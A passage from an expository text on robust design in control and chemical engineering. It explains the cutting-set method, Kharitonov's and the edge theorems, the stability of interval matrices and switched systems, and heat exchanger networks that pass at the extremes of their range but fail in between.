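So far the design has been fixed. An engineer who is still choosing the design needs one that passes under every condition, and might expect to have to include every corner in the calculation. Mutapcic and Boyd's *cutting-set method* builds a much shorter list as it goes along:

1. Start with a list that contains only the expected condition.
2. Find the best design that passes under every condition on the list.
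3. Search the whole uncertainty set for the condition that this design violates most.
4. If the violation is larger than a chosen tolerance, add that condition to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

For example, a meter has to estimate u², where u is a voltage between 0 and 1, but its cheap circuit can only multiply u by a fixed number x. The designer wants to choose x to minimize the largest value of the error |u² − xu|. The expected voltage is 0.5.

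| Round | Voltages on the list | Best x for the list | Largest error on the list | Largest error anywhere | Voltage where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.174 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1, 0.417 | 0.828 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.414 |

In the third round the two errors agree to three decimal places, so the designer can stop. A designer who considered only the extreme voltages, 0 and 1, would choose x = 1. That meter has no error at either end but an error of 0.25 in the middle.

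Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the method always stops if the search in step 3 is exact. Whenever the method continues, its current design violates some condition by more than the tolerance V. Every later design must pass under that condition. If changing the design by one unit changes g by at most G, each later design must therefore be more than V/G away from the current one. Only finitely many designs that far apart fit into a bounded region. If the region has radius R and the design has n adjustable numbers, the number of rounds is at most

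(RG/V + 1)^n

This limit can be enormous, but in the paper's simulations the method usually needed about ten rounds and sometimes a few tens. The proof doesn't require that g be convex in the uncertain conditions or that the worst case be at a corner.

One test of the method used an array of 40 antennas that should receive signals from one direction and reject signals from others. Both coordinates of each antenna's position were uncertain by 3 per cent of a wavelength, which makes 80 parameters and about 10^24 corners. Each antenna contributes separately to the array's response, so the method could find each antenna's worst position on its own and calculate the overall worst case to within 0.76 per cent. An antenna's worst position is not always at a corner. The method reached a very good design in 10 rounds and met its tolerance in 20. On a scale where the response to the wanted signal is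 at least 1, the strongest unwanted response was 0.205 with the antennas in their expected places and 0.212 in the worst case.

### The search decides what the guarantee is worth

If the search in step 3 misses the worst condition, the method can stop too early and return a design that fails under it. The designer would see no sign of this, because the design passes under every condition on the list and the search finds nothing worse.

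Mutapcic and Boyd faced this problem with two masses connected by springs and dampers. They wanted a schedule of pushes that would bring the masses close to a target state after five seconds, but the two masses, two spring constants and two damping coefficients were uncertain. They had no exact way to find the worst case, so they checked only the 64 corners of the box of possible values. After six rounds, the largest deviation from the target at any corner was 0.15, compared with 0.68 for a schedule designed only for the expected values.

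Mutapcic and Boyd wrote that the worst case was likely, but not known, to be at a corner. They then ran local searches from the corners and tried random parameter values, and found nothing worse. This is good evidence for their schedule, but not a proof. The random sampling that engineers use on larger problems is not a proof either.

Another quick search checks whether g rises or falls with each parameter at the expected condition, then evaluates g at the corner where every parameter has moved in the harmful direction. This gives the exact answer when g is linear. When g curves, increasing a parameter may be harmful at first but harmless further on, so the search can choose the wrong corner or miss a peak between the extremes.

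### Exact searches for convex requirements

Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues, in *An exact method for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems*, combine the cutting-set method with an exact search that works when g is convex in the uncertain data. The search replaces the hard maximisation with an easier one over a larger set, which gives an upper bound on the worst case. It also searches from particular conditions for ones that make g larger, which gives a lower bound. If the bounds differ, it splits the uncertainty set in two and calculates new bounds for each part. It keeps splitting the part with the highest upper bound until the bounds meet. This strategy, called *branch and bound*, can rule out a whole region without checking its extreme points.

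The test problems had 50 convex requirements and 100 design variables. The uncertainty set was the overlap of a box and a ball, and its curved parts made it impossible to list every extreme point. With 10 uncertain parameters, the method took 19 seconds on average and added about 11 conditions to its lists. With 30 parameters, it took 54 seconds and added 23.

The method also handles some requirements that are neither convex nor concave, but its running time grew much faster on these. In one set of linear problems, both the data and the execution of the design were subject to error, so each requirement contained products of uncertain quantities. With 10 such requirements, raising the number of uncertain parameters from 10 to 40 increased the running time from about 10 seconds to about 5,000. At 50 parameters, the runs took more than 10,000 seconds.

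## Does a system that is stable at every corner stay stable in between?

Stability is one of the most common requirements in control engineering, and in general it is neither convex nor multi-affine in the uncertain quantities. For one famous class of stability problems, checking a few corners is enough to establish stability everywhere in between, but in other problems that look almost the same, a system can be stable at every corner and unstable under most of the conditions in between.

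### Stability as a requirement

A system is *stable* if it settles back to rest after a disturbance. Engineers usually describe small movements with a linear differential equation, such as y″ + ay′ + by = 0 for a weight on a spring with a damper. Substituting y = e^(st) turns this into the polynomial equation s² + as + b = 0, and each root s gives one way the system can move.

A root may be a complex number p + qi, where i is the square root of −1. The movement then oscillates at a rate set by q, while its size changes in proportion to e^(pt). It dies away if the real part p is negative and grows if p is positive. A polynomial is therefore stable if all its roots have negative real parts. The requirement function g is the largest of these real parts, and the system passes when g is below zero. (At exactly zero the movement need not die away, so here the limit itself counts as a failure.)

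The stability of a cubic can be checked without finding its roots. The polynomial s³ + as² + bs + c is stable exactly when a, b and c are all positive and ab is greater than c.

Dzhafarov, Esen and Büyükköroğlu (2018) point out in *Pyramidal Polytopes in the Stability Region* that the set of stable polynomials is not convex from degree three upwards. A straight segment between two stable polynomials can therefore pass through unstable ones. Surprisingly, a corner check still works for a box of polynomials.

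### Four polynomials for a whole box

Suppose that each coefficient of a polynomial can lie anywhere in its own range, independently of the others, so that the possible polynomials form a box. In 1978 Vladimir Kharitonov proved that every polynomial in the box is stable if and only if four particular corners are. Four tests are therefore enough, whether the box has 32 corners or a million. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) calls his article a milestone.

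Stefan, Welters and Elsinger (2025), in *Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop*, work through an example with these ranges:

- constant term from 10 to 21
- coefficient of s from 46 to 50
- coefficient of s² from 38 to 40
- coefficient of s³ from 6 to 12
- coefficient of s⁴ from 0 to 1

The four polynomials come from a pattern of low and high values, which repeats after every four coefficients.

| Pattern, from the constant term upwards | Polynomial | Largest real part of a root |
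|---|---|---|
| low, low, high, high, low | 10 + 46s + 40s² + 12s³ | −0.28 |
| high, low, low, high, high | 21 + 46s + 38s² + 12s³ + s⁴ | −1.00 |
| high, high, low, low, high | 21 + 50s + 38s² + 6s³ + s⁴ | −0.77 |
| low, high, high, low, low | 10 + 50s + 40s² + 6s³ | −0.25 |

All four Kharitonov polynomials are stable, so every polynomial in the box is stable. In this example the coefficient of s⁴ can be zero, which lowers the degree. Kharitonov's proof excluded that case. Mori and Kokame covered it in 1992 by adding two polynomials, and in 1996 Hernandez and Dormido showed that the original four are enough.

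The theorem works because of what happens when s = iω, where ω is a real number. Since i² = −1, even powers of s become real and odd powers become imaginary. The polynomial's value then has these two parts:

real part = a₀ − a₂ω² + a₄ω⁴ − …

imaginary part = a₁ω − a₃ω³ + a₅ω⁵ − …

The real and imaginary parts have no coefficients in common, so as the coefficients range over the box, the value of the polynomial at a given ω fills a rectangle in the complex plane with sides parallel to the axes. The same choice of coefficients, with a₀ and a₄ high and a₂ low, makes the real part largest at every ω ≥ 0. The corners of the rectangle are the values of Kharitonov's four polynomials at that ω.

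Now suppose that these four are stable but some other polynomial in the box is not. As one of the four changes gradually into the unstable one along the straight segment between them, its roots move continuously, so at some point a root must lie on the imaginary axis, where the real part is zero. If that root is iω, the polynomial's value at iω is zero, so the rectangle for that ω contains zero.

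But zero can never enter the rectangle. At ω = 0 the rectangle is just the segment from the lowest to the highest constant term, and both are positive because a stable polynomial with a positive leading coefficient has only positive coefficients. As ω grows, the rectangle moves and changes shape, and zero could enter only through a side or a corner. It can't enter at a corner, because a stable polynomial has no root on the imaginary axis.

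Suppose zero lies on the bottom side, between the left and right corners. The value of a stable polynomial always turns anticlockwise around zero as ω increases, because each root in the left half of the plane contributes an angle that grows with ω. The left corner must then be moving down and the right corner up. This is impossible, because the two corners are the ends of a horizontal side and always have the same height. The same contradiction arises on the other three sides.

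*An elementary proof of Kharitonov's stability theorem with extensions* (Minnichelli, Anagnost and Desoer, 1989) also used only simple geometry in the complex plane. Stefan and colleagues think the usual moving-rectangle argument leaves some details unclear, and they replace the movement with a formula. Let X and Y be the real and imaginary parts, and let X′ and Y′ be their rates of change with ω. For each of the four stable polynomials, XY′ − X′Y is positive. At any other point of the rectangle, X is a weighted average of its lowest and highest values, and so is Y. Multiplying out shows that XY′ − X′Y is then a weighted average of four positive numbers, so it is positive too. X and Y therefore cannot both be zero, because that would make XY′ − X′Y zero.

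For a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c, where a, b and c each have a positive range, testing one polynomial is enough to show that the whole family is stable. The stability condition ab > c is hardest to meet at the corner where a and b are lowest and c is highest, so if it holds there, it holds everywhere in the ranges.

### When the coefficients are linked

Fu and Barmish object in *Polytopes of Polynomials with Zeros in a Prescribed Region* that coefficients rarely vary independently in engineering practice. In a mechanical system, for example, a single coefficient of friction typically affects several of the polynomial's coefficients. The possible polynomials then form a smaller set inside the box, with different extreme points.

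Suppose one uncertain parameter u, between 0 and 1, sets three coefficients at once:

s³ + (1.5 + u)s² + (1.5 + u)s + (2.06 + 4u)

| u | Polynomial | Product of the middle coefficients | Constant term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s³ + 1.5s² + 1.5s + 2.06 | 2.25 | 2.06 | stable |
| 0.5 | s³ + 2s² + 2s + 4.06 | 4 | 4.06 | unstable |
| 1 | s³ + 2.5s² + 2.5s + 6.06 | 6.25 | 6.06 | stable |

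The product of the middle coefficients minus the constant term is u² − u + 0.19. This is negative from about u = 0.26 to u = 0.74, so the system is unstable over almost half the range of u. The instability is also easy to overlook because the largest real part at u = 0.5 is only about 0.005, and an oscillation would grow by about a tenth in 20 units of time.

Kharitonov's theorem does not certify this system as stable, because the surrounding box includes an unstable polynomial, with both middle coefficients at 1.5 and the constant term at 6.06. A false guarantee of stability would come from treating the two ends of the segment as the corners of a box.

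Fu shows in *A Class of Kharitonov Regions for Robust Stability of Linear Uncertain Systems* that the corner check still works for linked coefficients if each uncertain parameter affects only even powers of s or only odd powers. Changing such a parameter moves the polynomial's value on the imaginary axis either horizontally or vertically in the complex plane. In the cubic above, u multiplies s² + s + 4, which contains both even and odd powers, so changing u moves the value diagonally.

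Kharitonov's theorem also depends on what counts as stable. A digital controller acts in steps, and it is stable when every root is less than 1 in size, whatever the sign of its real part. Fu and Barmish note that the theorem does not hold for these *discrete-time* systems. Fu gives a partial replacement, in which checking the corners is enough if only the constant term and the coefficients of powers up to half the degree are uncertain.

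### Checking the edges

For linked coefficients, Bartlett, Hollot and Lin proved in the late 1980s that checking the edges is enough. Their *edge theorem* states that if all the polynomials in a polytope have the same degree, they are all stable if and only if every polynomial on the polytope's edges is stable. Engineers get such a polytope when the coefficients depend linearly on uncertain parameters in a box. The cubic example is a polytope with a single edge, so applying the theorem means checking the whole segment, not just its two ends.

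Fu and Barmish extended the theorem to other rules about where roots may lie, such as keeping each root close to its own target. They require only that every forbidden position connect to points arbitrarily far away by a path of forbidden positions.

Their proof shows why the inside of a flat face can't fail unless its boundary fails too. Suppose a polynomial inside a two-dimensional face has a root at a forbidden position d. Its coefficients must then satisfy two linear equations, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part. Typically, only one point in the plane containing the face satisfies both.

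As d moves along a forbidden path towards infinity, the point that goes with it moves continuously. Polynomials in the face can't have arbitrarily large roots, because their coefficients are bounded and their leading coefficients stay away from zero. The point must therefore leave the face, and where it crosses an edge, the polynomial on that edge has a forbidden root. In a polytope of higher dimension, a flat slice through the failing polynomial has a failing polynomial on its boundary. Repeating this step reduces the problem to a two-dimensional face.

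Checking one edge involves only one unknown, but a box with n parameters has n × 2^(n−1) edges, which is 12 for three parameters and 5,120 for ten. Fu and Barmish noticed a gap between the two theorems. For a box of independent coefficients, the edge theorem still requires checking every edge and doesn't show that four corners are enough.

### Two stable matrices with an unstable average

When a system has several interacting variables, engineers write its equations as x′ = Ax, where x is the list of variables and A is a square matrix. An *eigenvalue* of A is a number λ such that Av = λv for some nonzero vector v. A movement in the direction v changes in proportion to e^(λt), so the system is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The eigenvalues are the roots of the *characteristic polynomial* of A.

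Write a matrix as its rows separated by a semicolon, and consider

A₁ = (−1, 4; 0, −1) and A₂ = (−1, 0; 4, −1)

Both matrices have the eigenvalue −1 twice, so both systems are stable. The average of the two matrices is (−1, 2; 2, −1), whose eigenvalues are 1 and −3. The positive eigenvalue makes the average system unstable, and its disturbances grow at the same exponential rate at which disturbances in the two original systems eventually shrink.

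In A₁ the second variable drives the first but nothing drives the second, so both eventually fade. In A₂ the influence runs the other way. Any mixture of the two contains both influences, and together they form a feedback loop. If the mixture has a share t of A₂ and 1 − t of A₁, its eigenvalues are

−1 ± 4√(t(1 − t))

With a 10 per cent share of A₂, the larger eigenvalue is already 0.2. The system is unstable from about t = 0.07 to t = 0.93, or 87 per cent of the segment.

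The entries of the matrix change linearly with t, but its characteristic polynomial, (s + 1)² − 16t(1 − t), is quadratic in t. The edge theorem requires coefficients that depend linearly on the parameters, so it doesn't apply to the characteristic polynomials of a mixture of matrices.

Unlike for this segment, checking the corners is enough for a box of 2 × 2 matrices, in which each entry varies independently. A 2 × 2 matrix is stable exactly when the sum of its diagonal entries is negative and its determinant is positive. For the matrix (p, q; r, s), these quantities are p + s and ps − qr. Both are multi-affine in the four entries, so if all 16 corners are stable, the whole box is stable. In the example, the box would include the corner (−1, 4; 4, −1), which is unstable because it has an eigenvalue of 3. The segment between A₁ and A₂ does not include that corner because one influence weakens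 as the other strengthens.

### A published corner test that was wrong

In an *interval matrix*, every entry varies independently within its own range. Such a matrix can be unstable even when all its corner matrices, which have every entry at one end of its range, are stable. Bialas claimed in a 1983 paper in the *International Journal of Control* that an interval matrix of any size is stable if and only if all its corner matrices are, but counterexamples appeared in 1984.

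Franzè, Carotenuto and Muraca explain in *On the stability of interval matrices* that researchers had long tried to prove a result of this kind. The hope was reasonable because the corner check works for a box of polynomials and for 2 × 2 interval matrices. A later result showed that it also works for symmetric interval matrices. But the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial are multi-affine in the matrix entries, and stability can depend on products of those coefficients. For a 3 × 3 matrix, the test ab > c multiplies a by b, and both contain the diagonal entries. The product can therefore include the square of an entry, in which case it is no longer a straight line in that entry.

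Similar claims continued to appear. Jiang published a corner condition for discrete-time systems in 1988, but Shi and Zhangs (1989) showed in *Correspondence counter-example to sufficient and necessary condition for the asymptotic stability* that the condition was not sufficient. Kim and Bien proposed an exact condition for polytopes of matrices in 1992, and Foo and Soh (1993) found a flaw in its proof.

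*It suffices to check only two special vertex matrices in Kronecker space* (2002) proposed a test that assumes all the corners are stable, converts them into larger matrices and checks only two of these. In *Comments on "Necessary and Sufficient Vertex Solutions for Robust Stability Analysis"*, Greco (2007) found flaws in the proof of another exact test that used a finite number of matrices. In *Robust Stability of Linear Interval Parameter Matrix Family Problem Revisited* (2009), Yedavalli conceded that earlier research on the problem, including Yedavalli's own, rested on a mistaken assumption. Counterexamples to the resulting tests had caused "considerable disillusionment in the research community".

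The unstated premise of a corner check is that a system stable at every corner is also stable in between. This premise misled specialists who were trying to prove it, as well as hurried engineers. Anyone who used one of these tests from a journal could have approved an unstable design.

### When every edge passes too

The edge theorem does not extend to matrices. Barmish, Fu and Saleh showed this in 1988 with an interval matrix that has two uncertain entries, so its uncertainty set is a rectangle. Every matrix on the rectangle's four edges is stable, but the matrix at (0.5, 1.0), inside the rectangle, is not.

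A simpler kind of system shows how this can happen. Suppose a variable that grows by itself at rate 0.1 interacts with one that decays at rate 0.9, and the strength of the interaction is x:

(0.1, x; −x, −0.9)

At x = 1 and x = −1, the interaction is strong enough for the decaying variable to keep the other from growing, and both eigenvalues have real part −0.4. At x = 0, the variables don't interact, and the first one grows. The system is unstable whenever x is between −0.3 and 0.3. The uncertainty set here is a single segment, so checking along that edge would reveal the failure.

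Now take two growing variables p₁ and p₂, two decaying variables q₁ and q₂, and two strengths x and y, each between −1 and 1:

p₁′ = 0.1p₁ + xq₁ + yq₂

p₂′ = 0.1p₂ − yq₁ + xq₂

q₁′ = −xp₁ + yp₂ − 0.9q₁

q₂′ = −yp₁ − xp₂ − 0.9q₂

This example adapts a construction from Gurvits and Olshevsky's *On the NP-Hardness of Checking Matrix Polytope Stability and Continuous-Time Switching Stability*. The system's stability depends only on the distance of (x, y) from the centre of the square. At every point on the four edges, x or y is at full strength, and all the eigenvalues have real part −0.4. Within 0.3 of the centre, which is about 7 per cent of the square's area, the system is unstable. An engineer could test a million points on the edges, get the same comfortable margin at each one, and miss the unstable region.

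Larger matrices require checks on faces of higher dimension, where a corner has dimension 0, an edge 1 and a flat side 2. In *The minimal dimension of stable faces required to guarantee stability*, Cobb and DeMarco (1989) proved that for n × n matrices, with n at least 3, checking every matrix in every face of dimension 2n − 4 is enough, and that checking only faces of lower dimension is not enough in general.

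| Size of the matrix | Uncertain entries | Corners | Dimension of the faces to check | Number of those faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 512 | 2 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 4 | about 7.5 million |

Each of these faces contains infinitely many matrices, so the result lowers the dimension of the problem but doesn't reduce it to a finite list of tests.

A more practical approach uses the characteristic polynomial. Its coefficients are multi-affine in the matrix entries, so the polynomial at any point of the box is a weighted average of the polynomials at the corners. An engineer can therefore apply the edge theorem to the polytope formed by the corner polynomials. If every segment between two corner polynomials is stable, so is the whole interval matrix. A failure on a segment doesn't prove that the interval matrix is unstable, since the polytope may contain polynomials that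 don't belong to any matrix in the box.

Franzè and colleagues count 130,816 segments for a full 3 × 3 interval matrix and more than two billion for a 4 × 4 one. Checking the segments took them 957 seconds in a 3 × 3 example, and they estimated 180 days for a 4 × 4 example.

They propose a faster test that encloses all the possible eigenvalues in discs. On the 3 × 3 example it took 0.05 seconds, but it guaranteed a stability margin of only 0.046, compared with the 0.209 they found from corners and segments. The disc test never passes an unstable system, but it can miss stable ones. On 10,000 random 2 × 2 interval matrices, the corner check, which is exact for that size, found 3,130 to be stable, and the disc test confirmed only 1,737 of them.

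### Hard even with a short list of corners

For matrices, the problem is hard even when there are few corners. Gurvits and Olshevsky proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether every mixture of n given matrices, each with 2n + 2 rows and columns, is stable.

Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Give each person a share, with the shares adding up to 1. For every pair who know each other, multiply their two shares, then add up the products and double the sum to get the value. If the largest such group has w members, the highest possible value is 1 − 1/w, and an even split among that group reaches it. For three mutual acquaintances with a third each, the value is 2/3.

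If one person has the whole share, the value is zero. The value is therefore the same at every corner, and whether it can reach a chosen threshold depends entirely on the mixtures. Gurvits and Olshevsky turn each person into a corner matrix so that an unstable mixture exists exactly when the value can reach that threshold.

They stress that this does not rule out solving particular cases, such as all the mixtures of three 8 × 8 matrices. If the number of corner matrices stays fixed, the running time grows only as a power of the matrix size. *A Complete Method for Checking Hurwitz Stability of a Polytope of Matrices* (Shao and Hou, 2010) gives an exact method that reduces the question to whether two polynomials are positive for every mixture, then settles that in a finite number of steps.

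### Matrices for which the corners are enough

The corner check is correct for symmetric matrices. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A is the maximum of xᵀAx over all vectors x of length 1. For each fixed x, xᵀAx is linear in the entries of A. The largest eigenvalue is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which makes it a convex function of those entries.

Franzè and colleagues tested the idea on 100 symmetric 4 × 4 interval matrices, each with ten independent entries and so 1,024 corners. Checking the corners showed that 81 of the matrices were stable. This took 3,331 times as long as their disc test, which identified 69 of the 81 as stable.

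Stability at the corners also guarantees stability in between for a wider class, the *normal* matrices. A matrix is normal if multiplying it by its transpose (rows and columns exchanged) gives the same result in either order. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for stability of a matrix polytope* (1991) shows that if all the corner matrices are normal, every eigenvalue of every mixture lies in the convex hull of the corners' eigenvalues. If the corners' eigenvalues are all in the left half of the complex plane, so is their hull.

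This holds because, if a mixture A has an eigenvector v of length 1, the corresponding eigenvalue is v*Av, where v* is the transpose of v with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. This value is a weighted average of the values v*Aᵢv for the corner matrices Aᵢ. If Aᵢ is normal, v*Aᵢv lies in the hull of the eigenvalues of Aᵢ, but otherwise it may lie outside. For example, if A₁ = (−1, 4; 0, −1) and v points equally along both variables, v*A₁v is 1, although the only eigenvalue of A₁ is −1. A disturbance in that direction grows for a while before it fades, which cannot be seen from the eigenvalues alone.

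### One certificate for all the corners

Few engineering systems have normal matrices. Another approach is to ask for more than stability at each corner, using a *Lyapunov function*. This is a measure of how far the system is from rest that keeps falling until the system stops, much as friction drains a machine's energy. For a linear system it can have the form V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive whenever x is not zero. The rate of change of V is

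xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x

If this is negative for every nonzero x, the system is stable, and P is a certificate of that. When one P works for several systems, it is a *common Lyapunov certificate*. Kouhi, Bajcinca and colleagues, in *A new stability result for switched linear systems*, write the condition for two matrices as

A₁ᵀP + PA₁ < 0 and A₂ᵀP + PA₂ < 0

where "< 0" means that the expression xᵀ(…)x is negative for every nonzero x.

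For a fixed P, the rate of change of V is linear in A. For any mixture of A₁ and A₂, that rate is a weighted average of two negative rates, so it is also negative. The same P therefore works for every matrix in between, so they are all stable, and the argument holds for any number of corners. The engineer still checks only the corners, but the condition being checked is now convex in A.

Suppose we weaken the influences in the earlier pair from 4 to 1, which gives (−1, 1; 0, −1) and (−1, 0; 1, −1). Let P be the identity matrix, so that V = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from rest. For both matrices, the rate of change of V is

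−2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂² = −V − (x₁ − x₂)²

This is at most −V, so V falls for both matrices and for every mixture of them. With the original influence of 4, the rate is −2x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 2x₂². At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this equals 4, so V rises there. No other P could work for the original pair, because such a P would prove that the unstable average is stable.

Computers can search for P efficiently because the matrices that satisfy the inequalities form a convex set. However, there can be too many inequalities to check, since a full n × n interval matrix has 2^(n²) corners. *A new vertex result for robustness problems* (2007) shows that checking 2^(2n) specially constructed systems is enough. For a 4 × 4 matrix, this reduces the number of checks from 65,536 to 256 with no loss of accuracy, although the number still grows exponentially with n.

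A common certificate can be too much to ask. Consider

B₁ = (−1, 1; −9, −1) and B₂ = (−1, 9; −1, −1)

Every mixture of B₁ and B₂ has eigenvalues with real part −1, so the system is stable for any fixed value of the uncertain parameter. But the two matrices have no common Lyapunov certificate, so an engineer who insisted on one would reject a safe design. A less strict method for fixed parameters lets the Lyapunov matrix P change with the parameter.

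### When the conditions change over time

B₁ and B₂ have no common certificate because a system that switches between them can be unstable. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) defines a *switched system* as a family of systems with a rule for switching between them. Examples are an aircraft that changes speed and a machine that changes gear.

Suppose the system starts at x = (1, 0) and follows B₁. The state spirals in toward the origin on a path three times as long in the x₂ direction as in the x₁ direction. Without damping, it would reach the x₂ axis at a distance of 3 from the origin. If the system then switched to B₂, whose spiral is longer in the x₁ direction, the undamped state would return to the x₁ axis at a distance of 9.

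Damping reduces these distances, but not by enough to stop them from growing. Each quarter-turn takes π/6 units of time, or about 0.52, during which damping multiplies the distance by 0.59. The distance therefore grows by a factor of 3 × 0.59, or about 1.78, per quarter-turn. If the system switches every time it crosses an axis, its distance from rest grows about tenfold with each full turn, even though at every moment it follows a system that would be stable if left alone.

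A common Lyapunov certificate rules out instability caused by switching. The Lyapunov function V is always decreasing, whichever matrix applies, so no order or timing of switches can make it rise. The same is true if the parameters drift continuously through the polytope instead of jumping between corners. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* notes that once a system is stable under arbitrary switching, designers can choose the switching rule for performance without worrying about stability.

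The in-between points also matter for a system that only switches between the corners. The matrices A₁ and A₂ with influences of 4 are both stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1. If a system alternates between them, spending 0.1 units of time in each, its disturbances grow at an average rate of about 0.99, almost as fast as if it stayed at the average. Gurvits and Olshevsky use this effect to show that a system can be stable under arbitrary switching only if every mixture is stable. This condition is not sufficient, as B₁ and B₂ show.

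*Polytopic uncertainty for linear systems* (2013) mentions the opposite case, in which every matrix in a set is unstable when held fixed but a suitable switching rule makes the system stable. So when a system's settings change, tests at fixed settings can wrongly predict either stability or instability.

Sometimes the structure of the matrices guarantees a common certificate. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, give an algebraic condition that amounts to all the matrices having only zeros below the diagonal in some choice of coordinates, which may be complex. Influences then run in one direction only, so mixing or switching can't create the kind of feedback loop that made the average of A₁ and A₂ unstable.

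Some systems are stable under arbitrary switching but have no certificate of the form xᵀPx, so requiring one can be stricter than necessary even for changing parameters. Engineers can then look for a Lyapunov function that is a polynomial of higher degree. Chesi proves in *LMI Conditions for Time-Varying Uncertain Systems Can Be Non-Conservative* that one such method, if the degree is high enough, will find a certificate whenever the system is stable for every way its parameters can change.

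## How can a plant pass at both ends of its range and fail in the middle?

A chemical plant can be stable and still miss its targets, for example by sending a reactor a stream that is too hot. *Area, Cost and Resilience Targets for Heat Exchanger Networks* (Colberg, 1989) includes two examples of this that Grossmann and Morari published in 1983. Both involve *heat exchanger networks*, in which streams that need cooling pass their heat to streams that need warming, so the plant buys less energy.

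### A stream that stays too hot

A hot stream, H1, enters the network at 583 K and must leave at 323 K. It first heats the cold stream C2 to its target of 563 K, then heats a second cold stream, C1, from 313 K to 393 K. Another hot stream, H2, preheats C2, and a cooler on H2 removes the leftover heat.

The uncertain quantity is H1's *heat capacity flow rate* w, the heat in kilowatts that the stream gives up for each kelvin it cools. It is normally 1 kW/K but can rise to 1.85. C1 and C2 have fixed rates of 3 and 2 kW/K. Heat passes slowly between the two streams in an exchanger when their temperatures are close, so the designers required a difference of at least 10 K.

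The network meets all its targets at 1 kW/K and at the extreme rate of 1.85 kW/K. But at 1.359 kW/K, H1 can't leave colder than 344 K, even with an infinitely large exchanger between H1 and C2. With the usual minimum temperature difference of 10 K, H1 gets no colder than 375.4 K, 52 K above its target. Colberg points out that this could have serious consequences if H1 feeds a reactor.

The cause is in the heat balance. C1 always absorbs 3 × 80 = 240 kW. H1 has to lose 260w kW in total, so the remaining 260w − 240 kW must go into C2. The two streams run through their exchanger in opposite directions, and H1 leaves it at the end where C2 enters. For every stream to meet its target, H1 must leave this exchanger at 323 + 240/w, and C2 must enter it at 683 − 130w. The difference between these two temperatures is

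gap = 240/w + 130w − 360

| w (kW/K) | Heat that must go into C2 (kW) | H1 leaves at (K) | C2 enters at (K) | Gap (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 563.0 | 553.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.359 | 113 | 499.6 | 506.3 | −6.7 |
| 1.85 | 241 | 452.7 | 442.5 | 10.2 |

At the other end of the exchanger, H1 is always 20 K hotter than C2. When w is 1, so little heat has to pass that the two temperatures hardly converge. When w is 1.85, a lot of heat has to pass, but H1 and C2 have nearly the same heat capacity flow rate, so their temperatures fall at almost the same rate along the exchanger. In the middle of the range, H1 has a good deal of heat to lose and its temperature falls about one and a half times as fast as C2's, so H1 would have to end up colder than the stream it is heating. That is impossible however large the exchanger is.

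The requirement function is g(w) = 10 − gap = 370 − 240/w − 130w. It peaks at 1.359 kW/K, between the two extremes, so a corner check can miss the failure. The network fails at every flow rate strictly between 1 and about 1.846 kW/K. A single extra test almost anywhere in the range would have exposed the problem, but an engineer who trusted the two extremes had no reason to run one.

Moving the cooler from H2 to H1 solved the problem. H1's surplus heat can then go into the cooling water instead of passing through C2, and the temperature difference in every exchanger stays above 10 K over the whole range.

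Adding equipment can make things worse. In a variant where C2 enters the network at 393 K, the original four-unit layout has the same fault, while a different layout with only three units works at every flow rate.

### When the harshest-looking corner isn't the worst

In the other example, a hot stream passes through two exchangers in a row. It enters exchanger A at 480 K and should leave at 440 K. It then enters exchanger B, where it heats a cold stream that starts at 385 K. The hot stream must leave B at 410 K or below, and the cold stream must reach at least 430 K.

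The uncertain quantities are the two *heat transfer coefficients*, which measure how readily heat crosses each exchanger's walls. Dirt on the walls lowers them. Each may be up to 20 per cent above or below its expected value, so the designer makes both exchangers 20 per cent larger than necessary.

The network passes when both coefficients are 20 per cent low, which looks like the worst condition. It fails when A's coefficient is 20 per cent high and B's is 20 per cent low. Exchanger A then takes more heat than planned, and the hot stream reaches B at 434 K instead of 440 K. With a low coefficient and a cooler hot stream, B heats the cold stream to only 425 K, which is 5 K too low. When both coefficients are low, A takes less heat and leaves more for B, which helps offset B's low coefficient.

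This failure is at a corner, so it is weaker evidence against corner checks than the first network's failure. Each outlet temperature moves in only one direction as either coefficient rises, so testing all four corners would have been enough. The engineer wrongly assumed that one corner was the worst for every requirement. Cooling the hot stream is hardest when both exchangers are weak, but heating the cold stream is hardest when A is strong and B is weak.

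The usual safety factor contributes to the problem. Colberg reports that if the designer makes A 20 per cent larger, B has to be 108 per cent larger to meet the specification under every combination. If B is 23 per cent larger instead, A can be 16 per cent smaller than its original size.

### Letting the operators respond

Operators can open a valve or turn up a heater once they know the conditions, so a plant doesn't need one setting that works under all conditions. *Flexibility analysis* is a set of methods for testing plants that can be adjusted like this. Colberg notes that many earlier researchers left out these adjustments, which made their tests stricter than necessary.

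Let z stand for the settings that the operators can change, and let f₁, …, f_k be the separate requirement functions, which now depend on both z and the condition u. The requirement function for the whole plant is

g(u) = the minimum over z of the largest of f₁(z, u), …, f_k(z, u)

The plant passes if the maximum of g over the uncertainty set is at most zero. This *max-min-max* test combines the worst condition, the best response to it, and the requirement that this response satisfies least well. The order matters because the operators choose z after seeing u.

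Suppose a heater's output z must match a demand u to within 0.2, where u ranges from 0 to 1. Then f = |u − z| − 0.2. If z is fixed, the best choice is 0.5, and the heater still fails at both extremes. If operators can set z anywhere between 0 and 1, they can match u exactly, and g is −0.2 for every demand.

Now suppose the heater has only two settings, off and full power. It matches the demand perfectly at u = 0 and at u = 1, but at u = 0.5 both settings are wrong by 0.5, and g is 0.3. The heater fails at every demand between 0.2 and 0.8. The operators can choose either setting, so the requirement has become an either-or one, like that of the two oil pumps.

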